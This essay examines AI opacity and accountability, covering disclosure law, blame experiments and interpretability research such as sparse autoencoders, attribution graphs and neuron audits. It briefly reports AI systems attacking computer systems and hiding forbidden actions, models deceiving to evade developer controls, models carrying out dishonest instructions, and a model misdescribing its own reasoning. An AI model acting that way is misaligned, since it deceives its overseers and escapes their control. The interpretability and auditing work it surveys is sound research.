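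A group of European legal scholars argue that explanations can make the problem worse, because an organisation may offer one instead of letting anyone see the original material. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the documents, data or code themselves, from communication, in which the organisation tells outsiders about them. The European Central Bank took the second approach when it said that transparency also means structuring information so that the public can understand it, while resisting access to the raw material. When an organisation only communicates, it decides what to include, and outsiders have little to check its account against.

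The explanation of an AI model's decision often comes from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. The company that sells the system usually supplies the explanation too, and has some freedom to choose what it reports. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income and savings in thousands of euros, subtracts 10 if she lives in a certain district, and approves scores of 50 or more. An applicant from that district with an income of 45 and savings of 10 scores 45 and is refused. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of 50, with savings of 15, or at an address outside the district. If it mentions only her income, the explanation is correct, but she won't learn about the district penalty, which she would have seen if the lender had disclosed the rule.

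The scholars were writing about a draft of the European Union's AI Act. Under the draft, providers of high-risk systems had to make them "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but could decide for themselves what that required. Regulators could demand the training data and sometimes the source code, but had to keep what they learned confidential. The final Act, adopted in 2024, addressed some of the criticism by letting people complain to a regulator. It also gave people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the organisation that made them. This right is valuable, but such an explanation is still communication in the scholars' sense.

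The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is their main example of what can happen without disclosure. Tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud. Some went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. Officials told people who challenged the decisions that they couldn't access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". Talk of an inscrutable machine shielded the authorities from blame, at least for a time. The families needed to know the inputs and the rules far more than they needed a theory of machine learning.

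Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, also think the metaphor detaches AI from the people and institutions behind it, but they distrust the demand to open the box. They compare someone who makes that demand to a visitor who has toured Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university. In their view, the politics of an algorithm lies in how people encounter, judge and contest it, rather than in something hidden in the code. They point to ride-share drivers who work out how to exploit surge pricing without seeing Uber's algorithm. But drivers see the results of many trips and can compare them with other drivers. A family that gets one letter about its childcare benefit has nothing to compare it with, so disclosure matters more to that family than to the drivers.

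### Whether admitting ignorance protects a developer

Developers can reply that they are stating a fact when they call their models black boxes, and Salvaggio and Nelson both largely agree. They can add that many of those who admit this ignorance also ask for regulation, which would be strange if they were trying to avoid oversight. Amodei, for example, wants governments to be able to block a model's release. Nelson herself says that some companies quietly wish for guardrails, so that careful firms don't lose out to reckless ones.

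The AI researcher Timnit Gebru doesn't believe them. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman market their systems as all-knowing and superintelligent when they should be discussing faulty, unreliable products. She accuses them of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. This misdescribes Amodei's 2026 proposal, because a government that can block a release isn't leaving companies to police themselves. Her point about existing law is harder to dismiss. Depending on the bill, a new testing regime might leave injured people free to sue, or it might give companies a certificate to use in their defense.

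Companies that want less oversight can also claim that AI models are not black boxes. When Andreessen Horowitz argued against heavy regulation in 2023, it told governments that the black-box problem had been solved. If talk of black boxes were mainly a way to escape regulation, an investor with so much at stake would probably not have wanted to deny that the problem still existed.

It is also unclear whether mystery is good for business. Salvaggio thinks it helps to sell AI, but Nelson told Green that releasing a product and then warning that it might wipe everyone out has produced widespread distrust, and that companies won't get the adoption they want while half the public or more feels that way. Both could be right if the same statements impress investors and worry customers. A company that has written that nobody knows why its model makes mistakes also can't easily tell a hospital's patients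 later that it had no reason to expect any.

### Experiments on blame and delegation

If opacity protects companies, people should blame them less when a system isn't explainable. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, looked for this effect in three studies with a total of 1,153 participants. Participants rated how much they blamed an AI system, its designers and its users for harm the system had caused. Whether the system was explainable made no difference to how much they blamed any of the three. They blamed designers and users more when they thought the outcome was unfair or harmful, but these judgements had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system. That depended on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense at all.

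This result is surprising because the same group had raised the opposite concern a year earlier. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) suggested that a system which gives reasons might look like an agent that deserves blame, and so hide its developers' responsibility. The later experiments support neither concern, but with an average of 384 people per study, they could have missed a small effect in either direction.

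The studies also tested only part of the critics' claim, because they compared explainable systems with unexplainable ones. Salvaggio and Nelson worry about what companies say. A closer test would describe the same harm to everyone, then have the company tell one group that nobody understands such systems and tell the other that it had skipped a test. Even that would leave out most of what happens after a real accident. Participants only read a short description, while a jury may hear weeks of evidence and lawyers' arguments and have to agree on damages, and a regulator can demand documents and follow a company for years.

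Opacity might also affect what people do before any harm occurs. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people rolled a die and were paid according to the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the number themselves, while others had a machine do it, which they instructed by, for example, writing a rule for each roll or setting a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

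| How the number was reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participants themselves | about 95% |
| By a machine following their explicit rules | about 75% |
| By a machine given a general goal | 12% to 16% |

By turning a dial towards profit, a person can get the same false report as by writing "if I roll a 2, report a 6", without having to put the lie into words. In further studies, language models were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

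The participants probably had a fair idea of what the profit setting would do, so the experiment is evidence about vague orders more than about opaque machines. A manager could easily give such an order by telling a system to "reduce unnecessary costs" and not asking how. But the sums in the experiment were small, nobody else lost their care or their job, and no colleague or auditor was likely to ask questions later. In a company, higher stakes and scrutiny could make people more honest, or they could make a vague instruction more attractive.

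### Blaming the operator and blaming the process

Accidents and lawsuits provide evidence that experiments can't, though it is less tidy. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in which the nearest human got the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral* crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

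One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable readings. One of them kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and hit the water within about four and a half minutes. The pilots did make serious mistakes, but Elish argues that years of automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying, and they then had to take over in an emergency. Blaming only "pilot error" leaves out the people who designed that arrangement.

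Singhal thinks that with advanced AI the pattern has reversed, and the *machine* is now the crumple zone. When people say that a model "went rogue", they attribute the failure to the model and leave out the people who supplied its data, ranked its answers and set its limits. He finds the same habit in law. California, for example, counts a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls as a critical safety incident if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But the statute also requires the developer to report such incidents, so it does not leave the company out, even though it describes the model as deceptive. Singhal himself says that the model absorbs the blame "in explanation if not in law".

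The habit is so common that critics of companies share it. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) argues that institutions should treat public blame as a signal of what went wrong rather than a nuisance to manage. Yet it summarises the UnitedHealth case by saying that physicians had approved care "but nH Predict denied it". The company says its physicians made every denial. Even if that is untrue, someone at the company decided to let the tool do those physicians' job, and the quoted sentence leaves that person out.

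*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), by Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, defines agency laundering as handing a task to a technology or process and letting it forestall demands to account for the bad results. An organisation that uses an algorithm launders agency only if it also uses the algorithm to obscure its own responsibility.

Houston's school district used an algorithm to rate its teachers. It bought scores from the software company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and used them in decisions about whom to dismiss. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. A teacher who asked why she had scored badly got no useful answer from the district, even though it was using the score against her.

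SAS understood the statistical software, but the contract the district had signed kept the district from learning how it worked. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that being unable to verify their scores denied them due process. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores.

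## How much interpretability research can now read inside models

SAS could have explained its scores to Houston's teachers because people had written the statistical method behind them. A large language model learns its own mechanisms, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review of the field, said that developers almost never understand them. Researchers have explained step by step how models produced some individual answers, and have found useful descriptions of many parts of some models. Nobody yet understands a large model as a whole, but these findings make it hard to defend Ruthenis's view that people learn little more from looking inside one than from watching an encrypted computation.

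### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

Researchers call the units in a network's middle layers neurons. An obvious way to read a network is to collect the inputs that make a neuron respond most strongly and look for what they have in common. Researchers who did this with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated meanings.

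The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept its own neuron. On this account, the model stores each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of values across many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

Three concepts can share two neurons in this way. Suppose "cat" sets the neurons to (1, 0), "car" sets them to (−0.5, 0.87) and "text" sets them to (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows from the same point, these patterns are 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adds the results.

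| Picture contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score for cat | Score for car | Score for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Text | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If the later layer replaces negative scores with 0, as relu does, it identifies any single concept perfectly. But when a cat and a car appear together, each gets only half its correct score. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. Large models have thousands of neurons in a layer, so they have room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other. Someone who studied only neuron 1 would see it change for all three concepts and might conclude that it had no particular meaning.

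### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to find the directions. Many have used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on recordings of the first one's activations. It turns each recording x into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this total as small as possible:

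‖x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Everything before "+ λ" is the reconstruction error. The rest is a penalty on the strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions instead limit how many features can be active at once. Either way, the autoencoder has to describe each recording with a few features from a large set. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is active and label the feature.

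The formula favors short descriptions, and the shortest description may not match the concepts the model uses. In the example, the recording for "cat and car" is (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with separate features for cats and cars rebuilds it exactly by setting both to 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it also has a spare feature that points along (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild the recording by setting that feature alone to 1, for a penalty of only λ. If cats and cars often appeared together, training could therefore produce a "cat with car" feature even though the model stored them separately.

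The penalty also lowers the measured strength of correct features. For a single concept of strength 1, the total is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f is 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9. A smaller λ would reduce this error but allow longer descriptions, which are harder to read.

Features that look meaningful may not reflect what a model has learned. An autoencoder can find such features even in a network with random weights, and the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish them from learned ones.

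### From features to attribution graphs

A researcher can learn something about what a model represents from a list of its features, but not how the model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs to study this process, using an 18-layer language model. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

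A language model has layers of neurons, which work on one word or word fragment at a time, and attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the neurons with 30 million features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the neurons' output. For each prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the original model and added "error nodes" to make up the remaining difference between the two models. They then calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later features and the final answer, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

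The resulting graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed or added groups of features in Claude itself and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

### Capital cities, rhymes and sums

In the simplest example, Claude correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The other route was a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

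When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento" although the prompt still mentioned Dallas, which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain.

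Claude also chose some rhymes in advance. Given a line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written the second line. Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the matching word. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because their method missed the rest or because the model doesn't always plan.

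For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised table for last digits, in which a 6 and a 9 give a 5. 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, so the two results together give the right answer.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the features behind its answer were the same as before, so its reply accurately described how people add but not how it had done the sum. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do them through a separate process.

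The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 also appeared in unexpected places, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year of publication. The journal's volumes are numbered as though volume 0 came out in 1959, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

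Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples from their successes. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the quarter is a rough success rate for one method on one model, not the share of the model that anyone understood.

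### Why two laboratories lowered their aims

The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for practical tasks, and got disappointing results. One task was to recognise harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that hadn't appeared in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each activation, did better than classifiers that used the autoencoder's features. The features leave out whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which a probe can still use because it works on the activations themselves.

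Researchers had hoped that features would improve this kind of monitoring, but a simpler tool that explains very little did better. That doesn't mean the features were false. A thermometer is better at detecting a fever than a partial theory of metabolism, even if the theory is correct as far as it goes. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would choose problems according to whether solving them would help make advanced AI safe and whether its own skills gave it an advantage.

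Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Some newer models also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more of what matters.

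Lindsey attributes the change more to urgency than to failure, so it is weak evidence that full understanding is impossible. But it shows that a leading developer expects to release and monitor models without fully understanding them. Amodei's hope of detecting most model problems by 2027 could still be met, since a detector may work without a complete description of the model.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

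Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread that evidence. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), he now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

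Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping the same size and training data. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judged 99–100% of those in the new version easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, rather than neurons that each responded to unrelated things. The large ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

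He attributes many apparently mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching the neuron develop makes sense of these inputs, which might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

His main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two poles separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model and gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI that year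 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The three figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on one scale. Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and for many of those the two jobs would differ. Cammarata says the number depends on how weak a response counts and what counts as a single thing, and asks readers to treat it as tentative.

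Labels need tests, because a determined observer can find a link between almost any two things. Goodfire published some tests in November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many groups of neurons. The researchers first removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups, and the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons had either a single kind of role or one role that mattered much more than the others. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally deals with tornadoes.

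inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each word or fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times. An explanation that has to mention 286,000 active neurons is too long for anyone to follow, even if every neuron has a clear label.

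The reply also found that Goodfire had left out an always-on expert. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Neither finding refutes Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, supported part of his case in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, password cracking and the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, as in the program John the Ripper and John the evangelist. An automatic description of the inputs that activated the neuron didn't mention John. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed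 two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

That result is narrower than it may sound. A neuron that contributes "Colorado" to one passage and "tornado" to another would pass the test because it never contributes both at once, but switching it off to suppress talk of Colorado might also affect talk of tornadoes. The measurement also relies on the J-lens, a recent technique for translating activity in a model's middle layers into words. It uses slopes to estimate how each internal value affects later ones, and averages the estimates over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions corrupts the average, and describe an improved version of the lens. It might reveal concepts that the first one missed, or drop ones it showed by mistake.

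Superposition may occur in a language model's residual stream but not in its neurons. The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads from and adds its results to. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress concepts in the stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons, but researchers still need to find directions in the stream.

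According to Newsroom America, other researchers doubted that the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they count different things. The small network A subtracts *twice* the excess from the total, so it detects when exactly one input is on. If it subtracted the excess only once, it would detect when *at least* one input is on. Both versions have the same units with the same labels, but they give different outputs when both inputs are on. A researcher could therefore label every neuron correctly and still not know what a model computes, because that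 also depends on how the neurons combine, and a model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of them.

### What would count as understanding a model

The algebra on network A predicts the output at the centre of the square, which was not one of the four inputs originally tested, and shows what would happen if someone changed a weight. It also covers the whole network, so no other part could change the result. Of these three things, research on large models has been most successful at changing behaviour and least successful at covering the whole computation.

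**Predicting unseen behaviour.** Tigges and colleagues gave short descriptions of neurons to another language model, which used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a second test, it predicted how strongly a neuron would respond to each word, within the range of strong responses. Substituting these predictions for the responses of a switched-off neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word fragments.

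These are real predictions, but 95% accuracy can be less impressive in use. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to 100 of every 10,000 passages, and predictions based on its description are right for 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. They would correctly flag 95 passages but also flag 495 that don't strongly activate the neuron, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. Using the description as an alarm would require a much lower rate of false alarms.

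The tests also predict what neurons will do, whereas developers mainly want to know what the model will do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, says the field began partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. The nearest result is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to help an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in models by fine-tuning. They compared each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning. A developer could do this too, but it would be less useful for bad behaviour that a model picked up in its original training, because there is no earlier, harmless version to compare it with.

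Changing the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento is among the strongest evidence that researchers understand anything inside a model, because they used the graph to choose which features to change and predict the result. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Their neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as Google DeepMind's features had been.

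An intervention can work even if the explanation behind it is poor. Belrose was right that developers can change a model by fine-tuning it without knowing how it operates, so a change in behaviour is evidence of understanding only if the explanation predicted that particular change. Even a correct prediction is weak evidence if the technique guarantees the result. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their technique guarantees certain early effects on other features, so they give most weight to changes in Claude's final answers. They also had to make some interventions unnaturally strong, setting the synonym features to six times their normal strength to make Claude give a synonym instead of an opposite.

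Looking inside a model can also show that its outputs are misleading. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and judge these methods partly by whether the model can still answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A regulator who saw only the model's wrong answers might think the danger was gone.

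Neither the graphs for Claude nor the J-lens covers a model's whole computation. The graphs don't show why attention moved information from one place to another, because Lindsey and colleagues copied the attention patterns from the original model. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", a crucial step appears to work by changing where the model attends, so the graph couldn't show it. The graphs also contain error nodes, which no one can interpret. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They say these concepts sit on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing.

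Researchers can measure what an explanation leaves out by running the model with only the explained part. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders then available usually made a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He noted that even a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. Goodfire's 2.9% rise looks much better. If doubling the computing power lowered the loss by 5%, a 2.9% rise would be like training with about two-thirds of the power. But Tigges and colleagues got that figure by keeping the strongest neurons unchanged. Replacing all of those neurons with written descriptions at once would be a much harder test.

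Even a very small rise in loss wouldn't be enough to show that a model is safe, because researchers measure loss on ordinary text. In the earlier formula, removing the term c · relu(x − 10) wouldn't increase the loss on the training inputs, so the term would seem unimportant in this kind of test, even though it badly distorts the output at x = 12. A model's worst behaviour may likewise depend on neurons that are inactive in nearly all the text researchers use to test their explanations.

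## Whether more understandable models could have been built

Interpretability researchers are trying to make sense of models that nobody trained to be readable. Developers could have aimed for readability as well as accuracy. If a readable model could have done the same job with reasonable effort and expense, whoever chose the unreadable one is responsible for its opacity. If no such model was possible, the developer still has to justify releasing the one it built, as Kroll argues, but it would be unfair to blame the developer for lacking a description it had no way to get.

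### Rudin's case against unnecessary black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models for decisions that can ruin lives. She means models whose designers restrict their form so that people can follow them, such as a short list of if-then rules or a score that adds up a few points. She calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated to follow or is kept secret.

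Rudin calls it a myth that a model always has to be complicated to be accurate. Her evidence comes mostly from tables with meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of arrests. When her team tried to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they compared differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by reading the models to find and fix errors in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model, which won a prize. She reports that such models predicted default as well as the black boxes did.

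Simple models can be as accurate as complex ones because many outcomes are noisy, meaning that the same recorded facts can lead to different results. Suppose 100 people have identical records and 60 of them are arrested again. A model that uses only the records must make the same prediction for all 100, so it can be right about at most 60, however complex it is.

Noise also makes complicated models more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova and colleagues, 2023) argues that analysts then do better on new cases if they use simpler models, and that many different models end up about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of similarly accurate models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If the set of such models is large enough, it probably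 contains one that people can follow. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives mathematical conditions under which it must contain one.

Rudin acknowledges that readable models take extra work to build. Finding the best short model can be computationally very hard, experts have to decide what "readable" means in their field, and many organisations employ nobody who can do this work. She thinks that in high-stakes decisions, a flawed model would be worse than the extra effort.

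### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica audited. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, built rival models from ProPublica's data in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, to try to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years; 46% were. The table below shows one of their models. The user goes down the table and stops at the first line that fits.

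| Description | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Male, aged 18 to 20 | New charge |
| Aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences | New charge |
| More than three prior offences | New charge |
| Anyone else | No new charge |

A 22-year-old with one prior offence reaches the last line, so the model predicts no new charge.

No person wrote these rules. An algorithm called CORELS searched for the list with the smallest value of

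share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to correct the predictions for at least half a percent of the people in the training data, or about 31 of roughly 6,200. CORELS drops an unfinished list once it can prove that no way of completing it would beat the best list found so far. So when it stops, it has proved that no better list exists among those it was allowed to build. Older methods added one rule at a time and could miss the best combination, so their failures didn't show that a good simple model was impossible.

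Angelino and colleagues repeated the exercise ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the records for testing. The ten lists were nearly identical and predicted correctly for 66.5% of people on average. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, if a medium or high score counts as predicting a new charge. Results varied by almost two percentage points between test groups, so neither model was clearly better. Neither was very good, since predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time.

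A simple model can give degrees of risk instead of a yes or no, so it need not be less informative to a judge than COMPAS's score from 1 to 10. Rudin presents one that adds or subtracts a point for each of five facts about age and past arrests. A total of −1 means a 12% risk of arrest within three years, a total of 1 means 50%, and a total of 4 means 95%.

A readable model can still be unfair. Like COMPAS, the rule lists wrongly flagged black people more often than white people. In the Broward data, black people were on average younger than white people and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6), and the lists rely on age and prior offences. Angelino and colleagues say only that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can read it. This seems right, because anyone who reads the third rule can ask whether police charge some groups more readily than others. They don't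 recommend that courts use their lists.

COMPAS's developer, equivant, objects that critics exaggerate the tool's complexity. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes COMPAS as based on 137 variables from a questionnaire. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which answered a different paper, equivant said that most of the 137 assess people's needs and don't enter the risk score. The reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues supports equivant on this point, since it lists only 26 questionnaire items, plus two ages, for each of the two recidivism scores.

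The number of inputs matters because clerks make typing errors. Rudin calculated that if 1% of entries were wrong, more than half of the questionnaires would contain a mistake. At that rate, about a quarter of scores based on 28 inputs would rest on at least one wrong entry, compared with about 3% for the rule list, which needs only three facts.

Experts designed COMPAS from sociological research, without machine learning, and its published formula is a weighted sum that omits the weights. Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if the company published it in full. Because the company hasn't, outsiders have had to guess how it works. ProPublica concluded that scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record, but its analysis assumed that the effect of age is linear, as the published formula implies. Rudin and colleagues found that it apparently isn't,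 and that the score doesn't necessarily depend on race. Jackson and Mendoza, writing for the company, faulted them for treating the formula as the exact calculation. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, by Rudin and her colleagues, replies that the company had printed an equation. The company could have ended much of this argument by printing the weights too.

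### Images, speech and language

The case for simple models is much weaker when the raw data are pixels, sounds or words. Unlike a column headed "prior offences", the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels is useless and the model has to construct its own quantities from them.

Rudin accepts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to the lack of noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so accuracy can keep rising as models improve.

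Noise can't be the whole explanation. Many words could follow "For lunch I had", so predicting the next word is noisy in Rudin's sense, yet nobody has a rule list that does it nearly as well as a large network. A standard collection of handwritten digits has almost no noise, but *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that nearly every method does well on it. Rudin's argument also requires that simple functions can come close to the complicated ones. Some do for predicting rearrests, but nobody has found any that do for language.

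Designers can still make part of an image model readable. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of its training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training pictures. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from, and they do use these comparisons to produce the answer. But the network also learned how to measure resemblance, and a user can't see why it rates two throats as similar.

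### Language models built to be read

Stein and Raidl doubted that anyone could remove the opacity of learning, except in models designed to be interpretable from the start. Several groups have tried to build such language models.

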